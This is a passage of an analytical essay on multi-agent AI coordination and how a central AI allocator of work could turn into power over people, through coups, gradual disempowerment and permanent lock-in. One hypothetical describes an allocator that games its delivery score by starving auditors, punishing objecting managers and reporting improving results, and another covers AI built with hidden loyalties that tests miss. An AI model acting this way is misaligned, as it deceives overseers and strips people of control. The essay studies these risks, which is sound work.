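Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, debating agents by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. They explain the high figure for independent agents by the fact that nobody checks their work, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the combined answer. An orchestrator compares the subagents' outputs before combining them and can catch a contradiction or a missing fact. Debating agents can do this for each other, but did it less well in these tests. For example, errors from leaving out needed context occurred at a rate of 24.1% among independent agents, 11.2% in debate and 8.3% under an orchestrator.

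The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, taken from logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed 53% of the time on the four original task sets, so no team could fail even twice as often. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed 54% of the time, about the same as a single agent. This measure also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination. The ordering of the teams is believable, since teams that check their work should pass on fewer mistakes, but the gap between them overstates the difference a user would notice.

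### A hub that catches three errors in four

A small calculation shows how much checking could be worth. Suppose ten agents each plan water deliveries for one district in the relief network, and each has a 5% chance of making an error. The agency combines the ten plans, and one bad plan spoils the whole. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the formula. If *n* agents each err with probability *p*, and a hub catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance that at least one error survives is

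1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With no checking, *d* is 0 and the chance that at least one error goes uncaught is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. If the hub catches three errors in four, *d* is 0.75 and each plan has a 1.25% chance of containing an uncaught error. The chance of at least one across all ten plans is then 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or 11.8%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning a mistake in one district's plan doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. It also assumes that the hub has the same chance of catching each error, whether or not it catches the others. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a hub that looks for disagreement would then find none.

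The calculation also assumes that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. If it spoiled 5% of the otherwise sound combined plans, the failure rate would rise from 11.8% to 16.2%. If it spoiled more than about 32% of them, the agency would do better to leave the plans unchecked.

Orchestrators do introduce errors in practice. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in the final reports of three AI research systems and found that 84.7%, 52.6% and 100% of them began at the orchestrator. In the first two systems, the orchestrator had one of the lowest error rates of any agent, but its mistakes probably mattered more because so much of the report passed through it. Orchestrators can also discard correct answers. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the orchestrated team gave it only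 87.4% of the time.

### Later tests, with newer models

The early results have held up only in part. Kim and colleagues repeated the web research tasks with three newer models, and this time the centralised team beat the single agent with each one, scoring 48% against 45% with GPT-5.2, 44% against 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% against 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. Debate tied with the centralised team on GPT-5.2, beat it on Gemini 3 Pro and lost to it on Gemini 3 Flash. The hybrid never did best, although their fitted formula had predicted that it would with all three models.

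Central coordination did much worse in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations in which an AI model played a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. Of the 13 pairings of a model with a business that passed their main technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. The rule of thumb predicts a gain below the 45% line, but the team did worse in both of the pairings that fell clearly below it.

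About three-quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of its token budget. But when Yang and Shi removed the limit for three pairings, the team never clearly beat the single agent. It also didn't make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, which was the intended benefit of using more than one agent. The policy adviser in this design could not block a change, so the test does not rule out that a stricter checker would help.

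The orchestrator also gave orders without seeing a list of the database agent's tools. As a result, the database agent carried out exactly as written only a quarter of the orders to change a record, and 13% of the orders named a tool that did not exist. This is a small and much easier case of Hayek's problem, because a builder can show the orchestrator the list. In a small trial, doing so raised the share of orders carried out as written to 72%.

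Automatically designed teams have been disappointing too. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that automatically design and direct a team of agents with a single model that answered each question five times and took the majority answer. The teams usually did worse, at up to ten times the cost, and made significant gains only on very hard mathematics with strong models. They also did worse on a financial puzzle that Jwalapuram and colleagues had built to suit teams. A team designed by human experts did better on the puzzle than the automatic ones. Its central coordinator was an ordinary program that assigned fixed jobs, so the problem seems to be less central coordination than letting current models design the team.

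Some orchestrated teams outperform a single agent given the same budget, as a swarm did on three of four tasks in *SwarmBench* (2026). *OrchBench* (2026) offers one reason why results differ so much, which is that teams help when the work is too big for one agent to hold in its context. In its simulations, a team had a large advantage over a single agent (0.302 on the quality score) when the model could hold only 16,000 tokens of text at once, because the single agent had to keep compressing its notes. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.007.

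As models improve, a single agent can handle more jobs. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team, both using the recent model GPT-6.1 Sol, on plans for eight power systems. Their plans cost the same for five systems, and the team's cost slightly more for the other three. Very weak models may not benefit from teams either. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), larger teams improved the results of GPT-5 mini on command-line tasks but made almost no difference to the smaller GPT-5 nano.

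Jobs that do need many agents can also be done without a coordinator. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, built a system in which no agent assigns work to another. Each agent posts its findings to a shared store, searches the store for what it needs, and cites the posts it builds on. Posts with more recent citations rank higher in later searches. This is the stigmergy that Heylighen saw in Wikipedia, with a search engine added. With a small open model, going from one agent to 16 raised accuracy on web research from 38.1% to 65.3%. With the same amount of computing, the system beat both a design with a coordinator and one in which every agent read every other agent's work. It kept improving up to 128 agents, and when one agent was lost, the group lost little more than that agent's share of the work.

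This is the strongest result against the idea that large teams need an allocator. But the store is still a hub, because all the agents communicate through it and its ranking rule affects which findings they see.

The need for speed can also favour local decisions. *ROAR* (2026) compared one model controlling a whole team in an action game with separate models controlling each player. The central model could see everything the players saw, but it took about 1.5 times as long to respond. At the game's 40-millisecond setting, central control gave little or no benefit and sometimes did worse than separate control.

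### Superintelligence from a collective

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), considers what might happen if the members of such teams were far more capable. It describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and discusses four ways of reaching it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level. One is that many AGI agents coordinate so well that the collective is superintelligent even though no member is. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI.

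The collective could be a group agent, a group organised so that it can be said to hold beliefs and goals and act on them. One example is a fully automated corporation, whose aims might differ from those of every agent inside it. Somebody could design such a group, or it could grow out of a market in AI services.

Genewein and colleagues think that either central or decentralised coordination could work. In a decentralised system, agents would trade with each other, and auctions and prices would direct their efforts, perhaps to results that no participant understands. The argument for central coordination is that AGI agents could exchange information much faster than people, and many might be copies of one agent with the same goal. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AGI chief executive or politician might, almost literally,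 be able to talk to every employee or voter.

This argument is about what is possible, and the experiments so far support only parts of it. Large teams can work with or without an orchestrator. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for one agent. They suggest that agents might avoid this increase by sharing their internal computations directly instead of writing messages to each other.

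Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a team made up of copies of one model can become much more than the sum of its members. They attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to people working in parallel and specialising in different things. Today's AI teams often gain only from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are usually the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations, and they want research on how to influence which ones arise.

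## How would the power to allocate work become power over people?

An allocator has no power over site 12 if the site can ignore an order and carry on much as before. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that being in control means being able to set goals one could plausibly attain, and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, site 12 loses control when it can no longer choose its goals or has no means of carrying them out. Chin and colleagues think AI far less capable than a superintelligence could cause such losses.

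Control depends on who makes decisions and at what level. A medical site may lose its say over trucks and still decide how to treat its patients. People hand over decisions whenever they follow a timetable, and this doesn't in itself make them powerless. The danger begins when members cannot refuse an assignment, get it corrected or leave.

The power to allocate work could become power over people through five mechanisms. Some are already visible in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 firms, found at least one such tool in 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey defined these tools broadly, so some of these firms may use little more than scheduling software.

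### Punishment by assignment

Suppose the manager of site 12 criticises the agency's water plan at a public meeting. The next week the allocator gives site 12 the flooded hill road, the oldest trucks and a deadline it will probably miss. The site's record gets worse, which then becomes a reason to give the better jobs to other sites. The agency has broken no rule, and the manager cannot prove that the choice was a punishment, because somebody had to take the hill road. The other 99 managers may still decide not to criticise the agency themselves.

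The power to allocate work can become power over people even if nobody intends it. A program that favours reliable members will mark down those who refuse work, because refusals and failures look the same in its data. In Italy, the food delivery company Deliveroo scored its riders on reliability and on how often they worked at peak times, and riders with the best scores could book shifts first. A rider who cancelled at short notice lost points whatever the reason, so going on strike could mean worse shifts later. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system was discriminatory, though Deliveroo had already stopped using it.

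Amazon's warehouses are a harsher example. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which Amazon's lawyer described how the company tracked each worker's pace at a warehouse in Baltimore. The software generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, although Amazon said that supervisors could override it. The warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 workers at 451 Amazon sites. Of these, 41% reported an injury at work, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The survey recruited participants online, which may have attracted those with grievances, and Amazon rejected the findings.

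Software that assigns work does not have to be this strict. For *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (2019), Griesbach, Reich and colleagues interviewed 55 American delivery workers and surveyed 955. Every platform they studied used algorithms to assign and evaluate work, but Instacart controlled its workers' time and activities much more tightly than the others. How much an assignment can harm workers depends on the rules the company chooses and on whether they can find other work.

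### Seeing the whole

The manager of site 12 can see only that site's stock, while the allocator can see the stock at all 100 sites. If the allocator reports that fuel is short everywhere, the manager has no way to check. The allocator could also offer two sites different terms without either finding out, or notice that 30 sites share a complaint before those sites do. Hayek's local manager had the advantage of knowing things the centre did not. Here the centre has the advantage, because a manager who knows one site thoroughly cannot tell how the agency treats the other 99.

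Walmart gave its head office this kind of overview. In 1987, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, it began linking every store to headquarters through the largest private satellite network in the United States, so that head office could follow sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating restocking orders for each store and sharing live data with suppliers. Central managers decided what each store would stock and how much, and they negotiated directly with manufacturers. A store manager who disagreed could cite the sales of one store, but would be arguing with people who could see sales across the whole chain.

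Drivers on ride-hailing apps also lack information about their own terms of pay. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with British drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers, from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which software varies fares and pay from trip to trip. After the change, the drivers earned less, waited longer for jobs and found their pay harder to predict, while Uber kept a larger share of the fares. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and other changes in the market could explain part of the fall in earnings. But no driver could have found the pattern in their own trips alone, so the drivers had to obtain their data from Uber and pool it.

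### Cutting a member off

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that in a dispute within a hub-and-spoke network, the hub can withhold access to the whole network, while a member can withhold only its own assets. They count this as an advantage because it makes contracts easier to enforce. A relief agency does need some way to stop a site from selling donated medicine, but the threat of losing access works just as well against a site that has done nothing wrong.

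Suppose a site produces half as much alone as it does with the network. If the agency cuts it off, the site loses 50% of its output, and the agency loses at most 1% of the network's. In the trading version, suppose site 12 has six partners that contribute equally to its gains from trade. If one breaks off relations, site 12 loses a sixth of that 50%, or about 8% of its output. A trading partner can therefore put some pressure on site 12, but unlike the agency, it cannot threaten the site's survival.

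A hub can also cut people off by mistake. Several Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in these decisions had been little more than symbolic. Losing one app is serious for a driver who has just bought a car for the work, but other apps and jobs remain. A site cut off from the only relief network after an earthquake would have nowhere else to get fuel.

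### Replacing those who refuse

The agency's threats have limits as long as it needs the sites. If the managers and staff of 30 sites stop work together, the agency loses 30% of its output and has a strong reason to negotiate. AI changes this if it can do the strikers' jobs. Let *s* be the share of the network that refuses to work, and *r* the share of its work that machines can take over. The loss to the agency is then

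*s*(1 − *r*).

If machines can do 80% of a striking site's work, a strike by 30 of the 100 sites stops 6% of the agency's work instead of 30%. A strike by all 100 stops 20%, so the whole network has less bargaining power than 30 sites used to have. Even if the machines are worse than the people they replace, they only have to be good enough for the agency to wait until the strikers run out of money.

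This mechanism is easier to describe than to find in the historical record. In 2023 Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, partly because the studios could not make new shows without them. The result might be different with more capable systems. The value of *r* also varies between jobs, since AI can take over stock records and route planning much more easily than it can dress a wound. Nurses might therefore keep their bargaining power after planners lost theirs, which would make it harder for the two groups to act together.

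### Forgetting how to manage alone

After several years under the allocator, site 12 may still have a legal right to leave but no longer be able to run itself. Its route planner has retired, and nobody hired a replacement. Its records are in the agency's format, and the staff no longer know which local suppliers are honest. If the allocator breaks down, the site loses control of its work even though nobody else gains it. Chin and colleagues think humanity could likewise lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system taking it.

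The American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to take planning away from local staff. In the 1980s, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report, headquarters ran a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to direct each store during the day. The system determined when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, stated the aim openly: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." A manager who spent ten years in such a shop would learn little about forecasting demand. But the case doesn't establish that managers lost skills they already had, or that they wanted more discretion.

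Medicine provides more direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop, but it still suggests that experienced professionals can lose part of a skill within months.

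This kind of dependence is common and often harmless. Most city dwellers could not grow their own food, but no grocer controls them because they can buy from many others. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when people must rely on a single supplier for what they can no longer do themselves.

### Firms and states already allocate centrally

The main objection to this argument is that large organisations have always had allocators, and most of their workers are not powerless. Armies post soldiers, hospitals set rotas and Walmart decides what goes on the shelves. An employee who dislikes the arrangement can resign, sue, join a union or vote for stricter laws. On this view, an AI allocator might assign work better, but it would not change any of those rights.

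History partly supports the objection. In the 1880s the railway-car maker Pullman built a town near Chicago where it was both employer and landlord. When it cut wages without cutting rents, its workers went on strike in 1894, and the federal government sent troops that helped break the strike. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to give up the town. So a hub that could take away a person's job and home together existed without AI, and the law eventually acted against it, though too late to help the strikers.

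Each of the usual protections has a weak point that one or more of the five mechanisms could reach.

| Protection | How it restrains an allocator | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | A badly treated member goes elsewhere | Being cut off when no second network exists; lost skills |
| Courts | A judge can reverse an unfair decision | Evidence that only the allocator holds; punishments that look like routine assignments |
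| Strikes | The allocator loses work it needs | AI substitutes |
| Votes | A government can replace or regulate the allocator | AI substitutes, if officials come to need citizens less; information that only the allocator has |

For the systems in use today, the protections are weakened but still work. The Bologna and Amsterdam rulings show that courts can examine an algorithm's decisions. The Uber study shows that workers can use a legal right to their data to reduce the company's information advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention other laws that can help, including rules that let people move their data to a rival service and requirements for human oversight in medicine, finance and criminal justice.

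Leaving an employer has become harder in some industries. Shops that are not part of a chain accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007, according to research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite. They also report that add-on deals, in which a private equity firm buys a company to merge it into one it already owns, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. Targets have included opticians and car washes. The number of possible employers is slowly shrinking, but this is still far from a single national allocator of work.

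The objection works because the protections come from outside the network. A cookie company doesn't run the courts, and somebody it dismisses can still use a bank. But if an allocator also scheduled court hearings, assigned police patrols and handled payments, a person in dispute with it would need its services to pursue the dispute. The objection is therefore a good reply to people who fear AI management inside one firm among many, but a weaker one to those who fear one system coordinating most of a society.

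Replacing workers is the mechanism that AI changes most. Pullman could punish, monitor and evict people, and its workers had few other places to go, but it still needed somebody to build the railway cars. If rulers and owners no longer need people's work, leaving and striking lose much of their force. Courts and elections then have to do more to restrain rulers and owners.

### The operators take power

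An allocator that members cannot refuse might serve the people who run it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought (2025), describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They start from the fact that taking power has always required many helpers, any of whom may refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

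The argument needs three further premises. The first is that AI systems become able to do the work of the soldiers, officials and planners whose cooperation a coup requires. The second is that a leader can direct those systems towards private ends. Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader might do this openly, by deploying AI that obeys him personally instead of the law, or secretly, by having the systems built with loyalties that tests fail to find. A small group might also have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, weapons design or hacking. The third premise is that existing checks fail to stop the leader or group in time.

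In the relief network, the director could tell the allocator to send fuel to army units that support him and to delay food for districts that do not. If 100 human dispatchers received that order, some would probably refuse it or tell a journalist. AI dispatchers would refuse or report it only if somebody had built them to. The plotters would also have much less to prepare, because a central network already has the supplies, records and chain of command in one place.

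*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains the strongest published case against this timetable, although it was not written as a reply to Davidson and colleagues. They argue that new AI methods change the world slowly because organisations, habits and laws have to adapt, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. If so, armies and police forces would hand over their work to AI gradually, and legislatures would have time to respond. But much of this delay comes from people who insist on tests and safeguards, and a leader planning a coup has a reason to skip them. Competition may be a better protection, because no single group has exclusive access if its rivals have AI of similar quality, as Goldfarb expects. However, that does not help against a government that controls the only AI in its own army.

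### The allocator pursues aims of its own

A second possibility is that the operators lose control as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses a 2022 argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He supposes that a highly capable system can plan and act over long periods and has objectives that conflict with human interests. Even if it were not conscious or hostile, such a system might try to gain more control over resources and decisions, because that control is useful for many different objectives. This would end in disaster only if the people in charge also failed to notice or correct the problem in time.

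Suppose the agency scores its allocator on litres of clean water delivered on time. Audits that hold up trucks lower the score, and so do managers who reject orders. An allocator that planned far enough ahead might give auditors less to inspect and move stock away from the managers who object most. Its reports would show deliveries improving. It could use all five mechanisms because the agency had already given it the power to assign work, see all the data and cut off sites.

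Sienicki and Sienicki object that capable AI systems do not necessarily seek power or resist intervention. Whether one does depends on the system and the constraints around it. They describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand and stop them. The gap could widen while existing safeguards were still more than adequate, or it could stay the same size and be unsafe throughout. There is no agreed way to measure either the systems' capabilities or people's ability to understand and stop them.

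Central allocation would make it easier for a system with aims of its own to gain power, because much of that power would already be concentrated at the hub. It would also give inspectors one system to watch instead of thousands, but this helps only if they can get their information from somewhere other than the allocator.

### Influence drains away

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a degree of public consent. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, competition will push organisations to use it, because those that rely on slower and more expensive humans will lose ground. The institutions will then have less reason to respond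 to what people want. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that withdrawing labour, choosing what to buy and voting may therefore all become weaker checks on these institutions.

The argument also requires the losses of influence to reinforce each other. For example, owners of automated firms might use their wealth to influence laws, which might then make it easier to do without workers. If the losses didn't reinforce each other, people who lost influence in the economy could use the state to win it back.

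In the relief network, power could shift this way without anyone intending harm. The agency automates route planning to save fuel, then stock control, then the hiring of drivers. Each change helps the people the network serves. Ten years later, the site managers still vote at the monthly meeting, but their votes change nothing because nobody there understands the plan well enough to propose another one.

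Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, reply that "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint." People who delegate authority may still have the right to take it back, other systems they could use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument that people will be permanently disempowered has to explain how all of these would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that important decisions pass to AI, that humans lose meaningful agency, and that no realistic way to restore it remains. Evidence that firms are delegating more supports only the first step.

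Their objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that its later steps are unlikely. Existing societies offer mixed evidence on whether influence depends on being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have considerable political power in many democracies because they vote. Governments funded by oil need taxpayers less, and many of them are autocracies, but Norway had firm democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. These cases suggest that people can keep their influence after they stop being economically necessary if strong institutions are already in place. However, all of these societies still depend on human soldiers, police and officials, a safeguard that full automation would also remove.

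### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read the group's results and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts estimated the severity of a risk only if they claimed relevant knowledge of it. For concentration of power, 80 did, and for loss of human agency, 127 did.

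Experts estimated, on average, an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that the concentration of power and resources through AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The estimate fell to 11% if they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The same efforts cut the estimated risk from competition between AI developers by more, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert said concentrated power persists because the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included the concentration of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

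The 18% covers more than the risk of a coup, including the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. On the scale used, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was catastrophic, as were a million deaths or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". One expert who expected serious harm was thinking mainly of dominant companies squeezing AI start-ups out of the market, which is a problem of competition policy. Another imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance, which resembles the abuse of a hub.

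The study defines loss of human agency as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that could leave people disempowered. It was not among the five most severe risks. With practical efforts to reduce it, its estimated chance of catastrophe was between about 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and it was not among the five that stayed above 10%. An expert who cited gradual disempowerment put the figure at 10% without such efforts and 5% with them. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that it could not simply turn them off.

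These estimates are informed opinions, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Respondents disagreed more about risks such as concentration of power, which have no historical rate to start from. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that safeguards inside AI models may do little about market concentration or the replacement of human labour. The questions also covered only five years, so a loss of influence that began in the 2020s and took 30 years would hardly have affected the answers.

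## Could such control become permanent?

Many critics of central control worry that it could last for centuries. They call this danger lock-in, a state in which nobody can change certain values, rulers or institutions for a very long time. Suppose the relief agency's charter gives the agency the final say over every site's fuel. The charter would be locked in if the allocator enforced it against everybody, including judges and legislators who wanted to change it, but not if a court or parliament could still amend it.

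Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in from a given moment if its long-run fate was uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. This includes the rule of someone who could give up power but almost certainly never will, which a definition based on whether control can end would miss. It also includes a ban on slavery that no future government has any real chance of reversing. Lock-in can therefore be good or bad, and it comes in degrees.

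### One decision-maker at the top

Lock-in is easiest to imagine under a single world authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The relief agency is far from being a singleton, since it answers to a government that has rivals.

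Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. He uses the word "agency" so broadly that a singleton might have no government at all. For example, all advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values, or a single moral code might spread because its followers favoured each other and outsiders did better by joining.

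A singleton does not have to be a tyranny. Its members could pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and they or their elected representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might do little except keep the peace, and people might hardly notice it.

A singleton and lock-in can each occur without the other. A world republic would be a singleton, but it could change its policies at every election. Separate countries could each lock in their own regimes if defence became much easier than attack, or if they built AI systems to enforce a treaty that none of them could break.

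Bostrom suggests that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop any challenge from within. Part of this is true by definition, because an agency that can prevent every threat will not fall to one. It is unclear whether any government or machine could have that ability. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international institutions. But the widest of these institutions, such as the United Nations, have little power over their members, so the trend is weak evidence for an authority that nobody could resist.

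### Why regimes end, and what AI could change

Past regimes have ended for several reasons. Stalin ruled until he died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later. Oliver Cromwell left England to his son Richard, who lasted less than nine months. In December 1989 the Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Argentina's junta made a disastrous mistake by invading the Falkland Islands in 1982 and gave up power the following year.

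Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove such causes. In Forethought's account of their argument, a dominant world power wants to fix a constitution for good. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It designs all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anybody from building disloyal systems. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the system behaves) in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the power can run the original again to check that they still have the same goal. This would be like having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton rule on disputes about the American constitution.

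An enforcer of this kind would not die or need an heir. A ruler might also avoid death, and Forethought gives the example of a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Loyal machines would not defect, and neither would citizens if the regime could choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps eventually the children, that made up its population. Forethought points out that such a regime would not need to spy on anyone. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and once people had invented everything there was to invent, no new technology could upset the rulers' plans.

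Keeping several copies of an enforcer can make it much more reliable, provided that the copies fail independently. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Every year the copies vote, and the majority replaces any copy that differs. The original is lost only if at least three of the five become corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.001%.

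The vote protects only the file. If training gave the AGI a goal slightly different from the one in the constitution, all five copies would have the same fault, and the vote would preserve it. That would be a failure for the rulers, but the resulting control could last just as long.

Copying and loyalty protect such control least against outside rivals. The argument deals with this threat by assuming either that one power already dominates the world or that attacking others is no longer worthwhile.

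### The arithmetic of survival

Let *p* be the chance that a regime loses control in any one year. If *p* never changes, the chance that the regime lasts *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ.

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. If the risk is 0.001% a year, it has about a 99% chance of lasting a millennium but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million years. With any constant risk above zero, however small, the regime eventually ends.

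Historical rates offer a comparison for these numbers. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found that 168 empires from the past five thousand years lasted 298 years on average, and that their lifetimes fit a constant yearly chance of collapse. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) found a roughly constant mortality rate among more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies, with a half-life of about a decade. The table converts each rate into a chance of survival and adds the two imaginary regimes.

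| | Chance of ending in a year | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperor's reign | 6.7% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| Public company | 5.6% | 0.3% | Practically none |
| Imaginary regime | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Empire | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% |
| Imaginary regime with AI | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

The formula predicts that about six of the 168 empires would reach a thousand years, and at least five did. At the rates in the table, an average empire would last about 20 average reigns, so most successions did not bring the empire down. The comparison is rough because the lists cover different places, but an immortal emperor would probably have reduced the risk to his empire only modestly.

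At a constant rate, a regime is as likely to fall in its five-hundredth year as in its fifth. For states, this may hold only after the first two centuries or so. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 premodern states, led by Marten Scheffer, in which the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This conflicts with Ciliberti's result for young states, though the two studies also define their subjects differently. Neither suggests that states become safer as they age.

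The formula also treats *p* as one number, although it is the sum of several risks. Suppose death, succession, defection, rivals and error each have a 0.2% chance of ending a regime in a given year, or about 1% in all. If AI removed four of these risks, the regime's chance of lasting a millennium would rise from 0.004% to about 13.5%, but it would still probably fall within 350 years. An argument for lock-in over thousands of years therefore has to address every cause, including rivals.

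Uncertainty about *p*, however, makes very long survival more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that a regime's yearly risk is 1% or 0.001%. Its chance of surviving a millennium is the average of its chances under each risk, which is nearly 50%. Using the average yearly risk of about 0.5% would wrongly give a chance of less than 1%. Someone who thinks the technology for lock-in will probably fail can therefore still have good reason to worry about control that lasts a very long time.

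Forethought rejects the assumption that rulers face a constant risk of losing power. Rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each step has a 10% chance of failure, the rulers have a 48% chance of completing seven steps, or 1,270 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each step, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

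This is how control could become literally permanent. But if rulers had often managed to use their security to stay secure, empires and companies should have become harder to bring down as they aged, and in these studies they did not. Forethought replies that a history of constant change doesn't show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. That is fair, but it leaves the argument for permanent control resting almost entirely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

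### A company run by copies of one mind

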